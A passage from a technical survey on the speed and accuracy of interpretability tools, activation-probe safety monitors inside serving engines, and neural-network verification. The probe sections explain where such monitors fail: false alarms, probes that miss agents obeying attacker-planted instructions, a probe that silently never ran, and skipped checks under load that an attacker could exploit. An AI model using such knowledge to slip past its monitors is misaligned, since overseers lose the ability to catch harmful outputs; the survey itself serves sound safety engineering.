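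The measured time for Guided-AP includes the gradient passes, all 256 measurements, choosing the neurons and fitting the correction. Its main competitor uses the same amount of time to replace the largest estimates with exact measurements, and leaves the rest unchanged. On Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP still had 17% to 26% less error.

The second-order correction did poorly under these rules. On an H100, one product took as long as about 15 exact measurements, partly because the measurements ran in batches of 16 while the products ran one at a time. Correcting 256 neurons of Gemma-2-9B at five steps per neuron took 169 seconds, longer than measuring all 14,336 neurons exactly.

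Guided-AP can also learn each component's typical error from earlier prompts and use it to decide what to measure on new ones. The total time for T prompts is then

setup + T × (time per prompt)

Setup includes loading the model, the calibration measurements and the fitting, and took 384 to 1,050 seconds. Where learning helped at all, Zhang and colleagues project that it would make up for the setup time after 1,900 to 24,000 prompts at the smallest measurement budget. At 1,000 prompts, spending the time on more exact measurements was the better choice in 108 of 120 comparisons, and learning was the better choice in none. Many circuit studies use a few hundred prompts or fewer, so this form of the method would usually take them more time than it saved.

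### Speed at equal accuracy

Attribution patching is fast partly because it gives a less accurate answer, so a fair comparison uses the time each method needs to reach the same error. Zhang and colleagues set three error targets, each a share of the total size of the true effects. The table gives the fastest time per layer of Gemma-2-9B among plain attribution patching, attribution patching with exact measurement of the effects it estimates to be largest, and Guided-AP. Speedups over exact patching, which Zhang and colleagues timed on fewer prompts, are in brackets.

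| Task | Exact patching | 2% error | 1% error | 0.5% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 125 s | 0.27 s (464×) | 2.1 s (60×) | 54 s (2.3×) |
| Completing facts | 53 s | 0.25 s (214×) | 21.8 s (2.4×) | 38 s (1.4×) |
| Subject-verb agreement | 69 s | 0.25 s (277×) | 0.43 s (161×) | 20 s (3.4×) |

Plain attribution patching meets the 2% target without any exact measurements. At the 0.5% target, most of the advantage is gone because thousands of neurons must be measured exactly. Guided-AP is the fastest method only on IOI at the 1% target, where it is 7.9 times as fast as exactly measuring the neurons with the largest estimates. It misses the 1% target for facts. For subject-verb agreement, 32 exact measurements reach that target in a third of the time Guided-AP takes.

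A researcher looking for candidates to examine more closely can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in an audit meant to rule out a mechanism. The reported error also depends on which components are tested and how error is measured. On a different set of factual prompts for the same model, Zhang and Wang found an average error of 61% on the five most important attention heads.

EAP's 1,800-fold speedup over ACDC was not at equal accuracy either. *PAHQ* (Wang, Yang et al., 2025) compares how well each method separates the edges of known circuits from other edges, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On IOI, ACDC scored 0.97 to 0.98 and EAP scored 0.70 to 0.71. They scored about the same on a task that involves comparing years.

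Researchers can also improve accuracy without returning to ACDC. For a multiple-choice question, Wu and Barez ran EAP-IG on the original wording and nine paraphrases and kept the circuit that best reproduced the model's answer. A circuit with 1.3% of the edges recovered about 60% of the model's behaviour, whereas circuits from the original wording alone needed about half of all edges. The search took 132 seconds instead of 9.5. Using more gradient points for the original wording took 238 seconds and did not give the same improvement.

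### Weights that move between the CPU and the GPU

Wang and colleagues kept ACDC's exact procedure but used 8-bit numbers to reduce the resources each run needs. Converting everything to 8 bits ruined the results, with scores of 0.53 to 0.58 on IOI. An 8-bit number is so coarse that the small change from patching one edge often disappears when the model adds it to a larger value. Their method, PAHQ, therefore keeps the attention head under test in 32 bits and runs the other heads in 8.

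The head under test keeps changing, so PAHQ stores the 32-bit weights in the CPU's memory and copies them to the GPU when needed. Without careful scheduling, these transfers and the separate calculations in two precisions used up almost the whole gain. A run on GPT-2 took 94 minutes, compared with 99 for ordinary ACDC. But ACDC tests edges in a known order, so the program can fetch the next head's weights while the GPU is computing. Doing this, and running the 8-bit and 32-bit calculations in parallel, cut the time to 20 minutes.

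| Method | Time on GPT-2 | Memory | IOI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, 32-bit | 99 min 18 s | 6.23 GB | 0.97–0.98 |
| ACDC, 8-bit | 27 min 47 s | 4.15 GB | 0.53–0.58 |
| PAHQ | 20 min 36 s | 4.24 GB | 0.94–0.96 |

PAHQ was faster than the plain 8-bit version even though it does more work, so part of its speedup must come from better scheduling and kernels rather than from lower precision. The slow version probably spent more time waiting between steps than moving data. One head's weights and the layer's output matrix come to about 3 megabytes, which should take well under a millisecond to copy, but the run took at least 170 milliseconds per edge. PAHQ offers little benefit to EAP, because EAP evaluates many edges together and would need to keep them all in high precision.

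Memory becomes a harder limit when the components are learned features instead of heads. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) changes one fact in Gemma-2-2B, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, and compares the model's feature circuits before and after. It uses a cross-layer transcoder, the relative of the SAE described earlier, with 426,000 features. The transcoder's dimensions imply about 14 billion weights, more than five times as many as Gemma has. These weights take up 28 gigabytes in 16-bit precision and 57 in 32-bit.

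The experiments ran on one GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory, which Friedman and Song call the binding constraint. To stay within it, they kept parts of the decoder in the CPU's memory and moved them to the GPU in slices. They don't report how long these transfers took. Reading all the decoder weights once in 16-bit precision would take about 35 milliseconds from the GPU's own memory, but at least 0.8 seconds over the connection to the CPU. A method that needs few passes can therefore still be slow if each pass has to fetch its weights from the CPU's memory.

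Checking the circuits by patching features in the original model took more compute than any other step. For 24 edited facts, they ran 154,345 of these tests in 10.3 GPU-hours, or about a quarter of a second each.

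## Activation probes inside a serving engine

A monitor on a public chatbot has to keep up with every conversation, while a researcher looking for circuits can wait a few minutes for a result. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the chatbot's activations as input. Developers train it on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. The simplest probe multiplies one activation vector by a vector of learned weights and flags the conversation if the result exceeds a threshold. The usual alternative is a text monitor, a second language model that classifies the conversation from its text. The chatbot has to compute its activations anyway, so a probe seems to add almost no computation.

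In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate that probes reduce compute by a factor of about a million. They trained probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. The probes ranked conversations about as well as text monitors with 8 to 12 billion weights.

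### The FLOP count behind the claim

A probe that reads one activation vector of H numbers takes about 2H FLOPs, because it does one multiplication and one addition per number. A text monitor with P weights uses each weight once per token, so reading L tokens takes about 2PL FLOPs.

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared both kinds of monitor on answers from Qwen2.5-32B, whose activations have 5,120 numbers. The smaller of their text monitors, Qwen3Guard-Stream, has 4 billion weights. For a conversation of 1,000 tokens, the counts are

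last-token probe: 2 × 5,120 = 10,240 FLOPs

text monitor: 2 × 4 billion × 1,000 = 8 trillion FLOPs

The probe needs about 780 million times fewer FLOPs. If it scores every token instead of only the last, the ratio drops to P/H, or about 780,000.

The same arithmetic reproduces McKenzie and colleagues' claim. Their preferred design, the attention probe, computes two numbers for each token, one for how risky it looks and one for how much weight to give it. Llama-3.3-70B's activations have 8,192 numbers, so computing both takes about 33,000 FLOPs per token. A text monitor with 8 billion weights takes 16 billion, which is 490,000 times as many, and one with 70 billion weights takes 4.3 million times as many. The count leaves out the FLOPs that produce the activations. McKenzie and colleagues explicitly assume that the monitored model is already answering the user, so its activations are available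 without extra computation.

Even if getting the activations takes no extra time, the probe's speedup over the text monitor is much smaller than the 780-million-fold difference in FLOPs. At an H100's peak speed, the text monitor's 8 trillion FLOPs take 8 milliseconds. The probe's 10,240 FLOPs would take a hundredth of a nanosecond, but starting any kernel takes microseconds. If the probe runs as one 5-microsecond kernel, it is about 1,600 times as fast as the text monitor.

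Probes are also less accurate than the best text monitors. At a 1% false alarm rate, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, while their best text monitor caught 55%. Guan and colleagues measured how often a monitor scores a harmful answer above a harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5. Their best probe reached 0.982 and both text monitors reached at least 0.995. Qwen3Guard-Stream also detected harmful answers sooner, with a median detection 3% of the way through the answer, compared with 14% for the probe that worked best during generation. However, it raised false alarms on 5.8% of safe answers, while the probe did so on 1.7%.

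McKenzie and colleagues suggest using a probe as a filter that passes uncertain cases to a text monitor. With one 8-billion-parameter monitor, checking only the 40% of conversations the probe was least certain about worked as well as checking all of them. This reduces compute by a factor of only 2.5, because the text monitor still accounts for nearly all of it. If the probe took a hundredth of the monitor's compute instead of a millionth, the total would rise only from 40% to 41% of the compute needed to run the monitor on every conversation.

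False alarms can use up more of the saving than the probe's own computation. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a study from Alibaba Cloud, points out that they accumulate when a probe checks the same task repeatedly. At a 5% false-alarm rate per check, ten independent checks raise an alarm on 40% of harmless tasks, and a filter that escalates every alarm would send them all to the text monitor. Stricter thresholds can miss the cases the probe is meant to catch. One probe, which predicted whether an AI agent would obey instructions planted by an attacker, ranked the agent's runs well, scoring 0.92 on the scale above. But at the threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed.

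### Activations that are not free

Only the company that runs a model has direct access to its activations. An outside auditor with only a transcript has to run the text through an open model to get activations for a probe. Guan and colleagues' probes read layer 48 of the 64 layers in Qwen2.5-32B. Running the model up to that layer takes about 49 billion FLOPs per token, six times as many as running Qwen3Guard-Stream. McKenzie and colleagues' probe reads layer 31 of 80, and recomputing its activations takes more than three times the FLOPs of an 8-billion-parameter text monitor. Such an auditor would do better with the text monitor, which is also more accurate in Guan and colleagues' test.

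The company itself still has to deliver the activations to the probe. Many probes run on the CPU, and the connection between an H100 and its CPU carries at most 64 gigabytes per second in each direction, about a fiftieth of the GPU's memory bandwidth. The table shows how much data different probes would need from Llama-3.1-8B for a 2,048-token prompt, at two bytes per number.

| Data copied to the CPU | Size | Shortest transfer time |
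|---|---|---|
| One layer, last token | 8 KB | 0.0001 ms |
| One layer, every token | 17 MB | 0.3 ms |
| All 32 layers, every token | 537 MB | 8.4 ms |
| All attention patterns | 8.6 GB | 134 ms |

At peak speed, an H100 processes the whole prompt in about 33 milliseconds. Copying one layer's activations adds negligible time, but copying the attention patterns (the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others) takes four times as long as running the model.

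### How hooks slow down a serving engine

A serving engine is the software that receives users' requests, groups them into batches and runs the model on them. vLLM is a widely used open-source example. Researchers usually collect activations with hooks, which are Python functions that PyTorch calls whenever a chosen part of the model finishes running. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) explains why hooks fit badly into a serving engine.

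A typical hook copies the activation to the CPU's memory and waits for the copy to finish. During that wait, the CPU issues no new kernels, so the GPU soon runs out of work. The wait often lasts longer than the transfer.

Hooks also conflict with CUDA graphs. The GPU replays a recorded graph without running any Python, so a hook inside it never fires. An engine that uses hooks must therefore disable CUDA graphs, and in Chen's H100 measurements, disabling them alone made each token take about a quarter longer.

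Kernel fusion makes some activations harder to capture, because a hook can only read values stored in main memory. If the activation is an intermediate result inside a fused kernel, the compiler has to split the kernel, which adds memory traffic. Splitting can also change the model's output slightly, because it rounds the activation to 16 bits where the fused kernel would have kept more precision. Yu and colleagues saw this when they captured the query and key vectors that attention uses to compute its scores. Capturing activations at most other positions left the output identical to the last bit.

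Fusion can also make a hook read the wrong vector. In vLLM's Llama models, each layer leaves its last addition to a fused kernel in the next layer. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), a paper on an open-source library for running probes in serving engines, warns that a simple hook then receives the feed-forward layer's output instead of the full activation. A probe trained on full activations would produce meaningless scores without raising an error. The library performs the missing addition itself, and a release test checks that its activations match those from ordinary PyTorch code.

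Attention patterns are even harder to obtain because FlashAttention never stores them. If a probe needs them, the engine has to go back to the slower direct method.

### Measured overhead of capturing activations

Yu and colleagues built a library, DMI-Lib, that avoids most of these problems. Each capture point runs a small GPU kernel instead of calling Python. CUDA graphs can include this kernel, which copies the activation into a reserved buffer in GPU memory. A separate CPU thread empties the buffer while the model continues running.

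One test compared DMI-Lib with ordinary PyTorch hooks and with NNsight, a research library for inspecting models. Three models with 4 to 14 billion weights answered 500 prompts on an H100, using Hugging Face's standard software rather than a serving engine. With seven capture points in every layer, PyTorch hooks added 34 to 60% overhead, NNsight 54 to 71%, and DMI-Lib 0.4 to 6.8%.

A smaller experiment on a model with 1.7 billion weights separates the effect of waiting for copies from the effect of losing CUDA graphs. The batch contained 64 prompts of 128 tokens, and the table gives the overhead for one step.

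| Method | Processing the prompts | Generating one token each |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch hooks | 114.4% | 116.7% |
| Hugging Face's built-in option | 106.2% | 11.3% |
| DMI-Lib without its GPU buffer | 21.6% | 63.7% |
| DMI-Lib | 1.4% | 5.1% |

Hugging Face's built-in option returns activations without disturbing the computation much, but it waits for the copies. The wait is long when 8,192 tokens' activations arrive at once and fairly short when there are only 64. Without its buffer, DMI-Lib falls back on Python callbacks and can't use CUDA graphs. The slowdown is greatest during generation, when the kernels are short. PyTorch hooks have both problems.

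In a live serving test, requests arrived at random times and each tool copied the activations of all layers to the CPU's memory. Even at one request per second, vLLM-Hook, a plugin for vLLM, raised the median time to first token by a factor of 10 to 15 and the time per later token by a factor of 5 to 8, according to Yu and colleagues. The ranges they report don't fully support the first figure. The median time to first token was 12 to 34 milliseconds without the plugin and 152 to 252 with it, so wherever the baseline was 34 milliseconds, the slowdown was at most 7.4-fold. DMI-Lib added less than 10% to the time per later token at up to 16 requests per second.

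DMI-Lib is still limited by the speed of the connection to the CPU. When Yu and colleagues switched on all 325 capture points in one model, including attention patterns, and only processed prompts, the overhead rose to 575–726%. With PyTorch hooks, it reached 807%. A larger buffer only delayed the point at which the model had to wait.

The remaining options are to capture less or to skip some requests. Choosing fewer capture points kept DMI-Lib's overhead between 0.4% and 17%. Skipping requests reduced one overload from 692% to 56%. Skipping may be acceptable when collecting research data, but in a safety monitor it leaves conversations unchecked when the service is busy, which an attacker could exploit.

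These tests copied far more data than most probes need. McKenzie and colleagues' probes read one layer, and a last-token probe reads a single vector from it. The large overheads affect researchers who record everything, or developers who put research code into production without changing it.

### Probes inside a CUDA graph

The GPU can do a simple probe's multiplication and export a single score of 2 or 4 bytes, so it doesn't have to send the activations to the CPU. To run with CUDA graphs, the probe's kernels have to be part of the recording.

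*Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulty of running a probe in SGLang, another serving engine. The probe estimates the errors that compressing the key-value cache would cause. This takes considerably more work than one dot product, but it raises the same engineering questions as a safety classifier would. On Qwen2.5-7B with CUDA graphs on, the first version, applied to all 28 layers, cut throughput by 52.8% and more than doubled the time to first token for the slowest 1% of requests.

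Wei and colleagues then tried running the probe on only one call in 64. Without CUDA graphs, this had worked well and lowered throughput by just 3.9%. With graphs, the overhead disappeared because the probe had stopped running. The test that chose one call in 64 was written in Python, so it ran only while the engine was recording its graphs. It happened to choose none of those calls, so the GPU replayed graphs that contained no probe. The run still passed the team's automatic check because the probe had collected data from all 28 layers during start-up. The team now keeps a counter on the GPU that increases each time the probe runs. Safety monitors need such a counter too, since a monitor that never runs raises no alarms and appears efficient.

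The version that worked fixes the choice of layers before recording. A simplified probe on one layer lowered throughput by 2.26%. Wei and colleagues then fused several dozen small kernels into one that took 12.3 microseconds per call. The fused probe lowered throughput by 0.94% on one layer, which is too small to distinguish from noise, and by 10.16% on all 28 layers.

These numbers fit a simple estimate. The tests ran on an H200, a GPU with the H100's arithmetic speed and a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second. At that bandwidth, reading the model's weights takes at least 3.2 milliseconds per token. The 28 calls take 0.34 milliseconds, which adds about 11% to that minimum. The probe's time depends on the number of kernels and layers, and hardly at all on its FLOPs.

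Gao's measurements suggest that reading one layer can add even less overhead. A hook on one layer of Qwen2.5-7B added no measurable time for single inputs and 0.067% for batches of eight. The test didn't include the probe, and it timed forward passes of about 26 milliseconds for an agent whose monitor reads one request before the agent acts. A chatbot engine that generates a token every few milliseconds has less time to absorb a delay. Still, the result shows that hooks are not always slow. Their overhead grows with the number of capture points, the amount of copying and the speed of the engine they interrupt.

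### A thousand probes at once

A provider may want separate probes for fraud, self-harm, malware and hundreds of other topics. *GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) tested 1,000 probes at once on Gemma-2-9B in vLLM, using one A100.

GateWatch's own probes are small logical rules over SAE features. In one example, a rule flags a message as spam if a feature for promotional offers has been active anywhere in the text and a feature for personal names is inactive on the last token. The average rule uses 3.8 features. An ordinary SAE encoder computes all 16,384, which takes 59 million multiplications per token for each layer. GateWatch keeps only the encoder rows that its rules use, so the average rule takes about 14,000 multiplications, roughly 4,300 times fewer.

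The program can evaluate one feature without knowing the others because Gemma Scope's SAEs use JumpReLU thresholds. It would have to run the whole encoder if the SAEs used TopK.

GateWatch saves less computation when many rules run together. The 1,000 rules in the test used about 3,800 encoder rows in total. If all the rules read the same layer, GateWatch needs only 4.3 times fewer multiplications than the full encoder. On layer 20, vLLM kept 97.6% of its throughput with GateWatch and 95.8% with the full encoder, a difference of only 1.8 percentage points.

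The designs differed much more when the probes read all 42 layers and every token. The table compares each design with vLLM running no probes. Cache capacity is the memory left for the key-value cache, which limits how many conversations the engine can serve at once.

| 1,000 probes | Probe weights | Stored per request | Cache capacity | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, buffered | 287 MiB | 588 KiB | 76.5% | 85.1% |
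| Linear, streamed | 287 MiB | 3.9 KiB | 99.3% | 95.8% |
| Small neural networks | 4,594 MiB | 588 KiB | 68.5% | 81.3% |
| SAE classifiers, needed rows only | 1,541 MiB | 439 KiB | 72.2% | 66.1% |
| GateWatch | 27 MiB | 0.98 KiB | 99.8% | 97.1% |

The two rows for linear probes cover versions that compute the same scores in a different order. The buffered version keeps an average activation for each of the 42 layers and applies the probes at the end. At four bytes per number, those averages take up 588 KiB per request. The streamed version updates each probe's score as soon as a layer finishes and then discards the activation, so it stores one number per probe. Streaming recovers more than 10 percentage points of throughput and nearly all of the lost cache.

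At eight requests per second, GateWatch also lengthened the slowest 1% of token times by only 5.5%, compared with 24% for the small neural networks and 96% for the SAE classifiers. Most of the probes in these tests were artificial or had random weights, so they were suitable for measuring speed but not accuracy.

Spanioli and David tested accuracy on 24 real classification tasks. GateWatch's rules averaged 80.5% with access to all layers and 74.0% when they could read only the last token at layer 20. Ordinary linear probes with that same limited access averaged 83.8%, and vLLM kept 98% of its throughput while running 1,000 of them. On speed and accuracy alone, linear probes are the better choice. GateWatch's advantage is that a person can read its rules, although the machine-written descriptions of its features are sometimes vague or wrong.

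### Waiting for the verdict

A probe that finds something harmful should be able to stop the answer, which raises the question of whether the model waits for the verdict. Khatri's library, Undercurrent, supports both choices. An inline probe runs before the next token and can end the request. An asynchronous probe reads from a queue while generation continues. For inline probes, Khatri estimates the delay per generated token as

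added time ≈ sum over probes of m × (t_c + t_p)

where m is the number of activations the probe reads for that token, t_c is the time to copy one activation to the CPU and t_p is the time to evaluate it.

On a laptop CPU running GPT-2, eight inline probes, each a small neural network, took 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of a 47-millisecond step. Chen's H100 needed 11.78 milliseconds per token with CUDA graphs, so the same 1.28 milliseconds would add 11%. Khatri expects the probes to take a larger share of the step on a GPU but has published no GPU timings. Undercurrent's vLLM version also requires running the engine without CUDA graphs, which on Chen's figures would add more time than the eight probes.

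Batching makes inline probes more disruptive. vLLM computes each step for all requests in a batch together, so if it waits for a probe on one conversation, every other conversation waits too. One of Khatri's example configurations allows a probe up to 250 milliseconds to return a result. In a batch of 64, one slow probe could delay all 64 users by a quarter of a second, long enough to generate more than a dozen tokens for each. Even with this wait, at least one more token usually appears after the probe raises an alarm, because vLLM checks for cancelled requests between steps.

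Asynchronous probes avoid the stall but can fall behind the model. Khatri tested a deliberately slow probe that needed 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as the model took to generate a token. When the queue could discard activations, generation kept its normal speed, but the probe missed about half of them. When the queue had to keep every activation, throughput fell by 53%. A provider could instead let generation continue and hold back the last few tokens from the user until the probe returns its result. This delays only the monitored conversation, as long as the probe keeps up on average.

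### Designs that keep their advantage

The measured overheads allow a rough comparison of probes and text monitors by GPU time instead of FLOPs. Qwen3Guard-Stream has about an eighth as many weights as Qwen2.5-32B, so it would add about 12% to the GPU time if it read every token the larger model processes, with similar batching. A probe on one layer added 0.94% in Wei and colleagues' test, which is 13 times less. Gao's figure of 0.067% is about 180 times less. PyTorch hooks in every layer would add 34 to 60%, or three to five times as much as the text monitor. These figures come from different models and machines, so only the rough size of the ratios is meaningful, but none is close to a million.

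A linear probe that reads one or a few layers is the most likely to keep a large advantage, provided that its developers choose the layers before the engine records its CUDA graphs and that the GPU computes the score and sends only that to the CPU. The probe's share of the running time shrinks as models grow, because its kernel takes about as long on a large model as on a small one. Four H100s sharing a model with 70 billion weights need at least 10 milliseconds per token to read those weights, and a 12-microsecond probe would add about 0.1% to that time.

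Probes can read more layers without too much overhead if the program updates the scores as it goes, as the streamed linear probes do. Probes that need attention patterns, copy every layer's activations to the CPU, or make a whole batch wait lose much of the advantage. Probes that must rerun a large model to get its activations lose all of it.

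## Formal verification with fewer subproblems or shorter proofs

Formal verification tries to guarantee in advance how a neural network will behave, even on inputs nobody has tried. A verifier takes a trained network, a set of allowed inputs and a property of the output, then either proves that the property holds for every allowed input or finds a counterexample. The usual property is local robustness. For example, if a network classifies an image as a 7, the verifier tries to prove that the network will still classify the image as a 7 after any change within a fixed limit, such as a slight change in the brightness of each pixel.

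Even a small image has far too many variants to test one by one, so verifiers calculate bounds on the output for whole sets of inputs. When a bound is too loose to prove the property, the verifier splits the set into subproblems and tries again, and a hard problem can take thousands of splits. Researchers often try to speed up verification by reducing the number of subproblems or the length of the proof.

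### Bound propagation on two neurons

Most of the networks in this field use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which can each be anything from −1 to 1, and two neurons, a and b:

a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = 2.5 − a − b

The property to prove is that the output y is always positive. This is true because y never falls below 0.5, but the verifier hasn't proved that yet.

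The simplest method passes ranges forward through the network. The sum x₁ + x₂ and the difference x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2, so a and b lie between 0 and 2, and y is at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. This bound is too low because no allowed input makes a and b both equal 2.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how the neurons depend on the inputs. For p between −2 and 2, ReLU(p) never exceeds the straight line (p + 2)/2. Therefore

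a + b ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

and y is at least −0.5. The bound is tighter because x₂ cancels out, but it is still negative. In a larger network, the verifier does the same through every layer, which mostly means multiplying coefficients by weight matrices.

### Branch and bound

The verifier can tighten the bound further by splitting the problem according to whether a neuron's input is positive or negative. The neuron is linear in each half, so it no longer needs an approximation.

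If x₁ + x₂ is negative, a is 0 and b is at most 2, so y is at least 0.5 and this half is proved. If x₁ + x₂ is positive or zero, a equals x₁ + x₂ exactly. The approximation for b then gives a + b ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3, so the lower bound on y is still −0.5. The verifier splits this half again, on the sign of x₁ − x₂. If x₁ − x₂ is negative, b is 0 and a is at most 2. Otherwise, a + b equals 2x₁, which is also at most 2. Both cases give y ≥ 0.5, so the proof is complete after five bound calculations.

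This method is called branch and bound, and its subproblems form a tree. A network with K neurons could need up to 2^K final cases, but most branches end much earlier. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists tree sizes of 163 to 2,535 subproblems for five small image-recognition networks. The search can also end early when the property is false. Whenever a bound is negative, the verifier checks whether the input behind it actually breaks the property, and if it does, the property is false and the search stops.

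### Thousands of bounds at once

All the subproblems use the same network weights and differ only in which neurons the verifier has fixed, and therefore in the straight lines it uses. A GPU can stack the coefficients of thousands of subproblems and multiply them by a weight matrix in one kernel, just as a chatbot service batches requests from its users. In the two-neuron example, the GPU could bound the first two halves together and then the next two cases together, so the five calculations would take three rounds.

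A search that picks each subproblem based on the previous result loses this advantage. In a hypothetical example, a GPU takes 2 milliseconds to bound one subproblem, 2.5 milliseconds to bound 50, and 10 milliseconds to bound 1,000.

| Search (invented numbers) | Subproblems | Bounded at once | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 20,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.2 s |
| Selective, one at a time | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 2 s |
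| Selective, 50 at a time | 2,000 | 50 | 40 | 0.1 s |

The selective search in the second row visits a twentieth as many subproblems as the plain search but takes ten times as long. It would have to finish within 100 subproblems to match the plain search's time. The search in the third row is a compromise that always bounds the 50 most promising subproblems together. It visits some that a more selective search would have skipped, but it finishes first.

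The penalty is smaller for small trees. Every search starts from a single problem, so even the plain search needs several rounds before it can fill a large batch, and a tree of 163 subproblems never fills a batch of 1,000.

### FocusBranch with parallel work switched off

*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a verifier's speedup came from its search and how much from parallel work. The verifier handles attackers who can change a few pixels to any value. A 28-by-28-pixel image has about 2.4 trillion possible sets of five pixels.

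FocusBranch first tries to bound all of these attacks together. If that fails, it can fix one pixel as part of the attack, then a second, and so on. Each proof that a case with two fixed pixels is safe covers about 79 million choices of the other three. The older verifier in the comparison, CoVerD+top-t-GP, always works with sets that contain all the changed pixels. FocusBranch can do this too. For each image, it times a sample of subproblems and picks the starting point with the lowest predicted running time rather than the one with the fewest subproblems.

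In the main test with five changed pixels, run on four H100s, FocusBranch proved robustness for 641 of 740 images, and the older verifier did so for 375. Both tools spread their work over several GPUs, but only FocusBranch also bounds subproblems in batches, of up to 4,000. Deng and colleagues noted this difference and then reran both tools on one GPU with one worker and a batch size of one. Most of these tests allowed five or six changed pixels, and each problem had the same time limit as before. The speedups are averages over the problems that both tools solved.

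| Networks | Solved by FocusBranch | Solved by CoVerD+top-t-GP | FocusBranch's speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 292 | 197 | 5.5× |
| Convolutional | 140 | 155 | 1.1× |
| All | 432 | 352 | 2.9× |

With parallel processing on, FocusBranch was 11.5 times as fast on the convolutional networks in the same tests. Parallel processing therefore accounts for a factor of about 10, which Deng and colleagues attribute mainly to batching. Without parallel processing, FocusBranch solved fewer of these problems than the older tool.

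This happens because each filter in a convolutional network covers a small patch of the image, so the bound on a neuron often depends on only a few pixels. If the attacker can still place even one changed pixel freely, the worst case puts it among those few, and the bound becomes loose. FocusBranch's planner therefore almost always starts with all the changed pixels inside a chosen set, which makes its search nearly the same as the older one.

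On fully connected networks, the better search helps even without batching. On four of the six, FocusBranch solved 268 problems with one GPU and no batching, while the older tool solved 201 with all its parallelism.

Speedups varied widely between networks. For individual fully connected networks, the speedup without parallel work ranged from 1.3 to 16.7, sometimes based on only a handful of problems. For convolutional ones, it ranged from 0.8, a slowdown, to 4.1 on the largest network. Timing noise also affects the planning. When Deng and colleagues repeated one test with identical settings, FocusBranch solved 18 problems instead of 15, and the older tool solved 12 instead of 18, which reversed their ranking. The single-GPU setup also put FocusBranch at some disadvantage because its planner had fewer samples.

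Parallel work helped FocusBranch on every kind of network. In total, FocusBranch solved 1,020 problems in this comparison with four GPUs and batching, but only 432 without them.

### Methods that change the order of the search

Three papers by overlapping groups of researchers try to reach an answer after fewer visits to the tree. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, introduced ABONN, which looks first where a counterexample seems most likely. It gives each unproved subproblem the score

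λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · p̂/p̂_min

where p̂ is the subproblem's bound, p̂_min is a negative reference bound, K is the number of neurons and λ is set to 0.5. The score is higher for subproblems deep in the tree, where the approximation is tighter, and for those whose bound is far below zero. ABONN also gives some preference to branches it has rarely visited, in case the score is misleading.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) describes Oliva, a tool that uses a similar score. One version always follows the highest score, while another makes random choices early on and fewer of them later.

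BMiner, by Ren and colleagues, skips steps in branch and bound. Along any path down the tree, the bound usually rises with each split until it becomes positive. Ordinary branch and bound checks the bound after every split. BMiner uses the bounds so far to estimate where the bound will become positive, splits several neurons at once to jump there, and then searches back or forward for the exact point.

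| Method | Reported gain in time | Compared with | Test machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABONN | Up to 15.2× on handwritten digits, 24.7× on photographs | Breadth-first search | 8-core CPU |
| Oliva | Up to 25× and 80× on the same two kinds of image | Existing verifiers | 8-core CPU |
| BMiner | 17–29% less time on average | α,β-CROWN | 8-core CPU |

All three papers list a CPU and no GPU for their test machines, so the baselines apparently did not bound thousands of subproblems in parallel. In each paper, those baselines include α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier whose developers built its bound propagation for GPUs. The gains are real for someone who runs a verifier on a CPU, but they don't show how the methods would compare with a batched search on a GPU.

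ABONN and Oliva look particularly hard to batch in their published form because each step selects one subproblem, splits it and bounds the two halves, then uses those results to choose the next. If batching made verification 10 times faster, as it did for FocusBranch on convolutional networks, a GPU baseline would cancel most of ABONN's best speedup on digits. Modified versions could select many promising subproblems at once, as in the third row of the invented example, but they would need new measurements.

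BMiner may suit a GPU better because its paths are independent, so a program could follow many at once, even though the guesses along each path depend on each other. In tests so far, the version that predicts the crossing point took 44.7% less time than α,β-CROWN in the best case and 16.7% more in the worst, when a jump went too far and the program had to search back. A simpler version, which doubles the length of its jumps, saved only about 4% on most of the networks.

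Changing the search order also helps mainly when the property is false, because the verifier must deal with every branch to prove a true one. Ren and colleagues tested Oliva on 500 problems, most of which ended in proofs, and it did much worse than in its own paper.

| Verifier | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliva | 284 | 44 | 328 |
| α,β-CROWN | 364 | 7 | 371 |
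| BMiner, predictive version | 373 | 12 | 385 |

In Zhang and colleagues' own test on one photograph-recognition network, the random version of Oliva solved 159 of 173 problems and α,β-CROWN only 58. A team that expects to find faults may well prefer Oliva, but on this evidence a team that wants a certificate of safety would do better with one of the other two.

Fewer subproblems can save time on a GPU if the search stays parallel. A 2025 addition to α,β-CROWN discards parts of subproblems that cannot contain a counterexample. Its developers report that it cut both the size of some verification problems and the total running time by more than half.

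### How VNN-COMP compares verifiers

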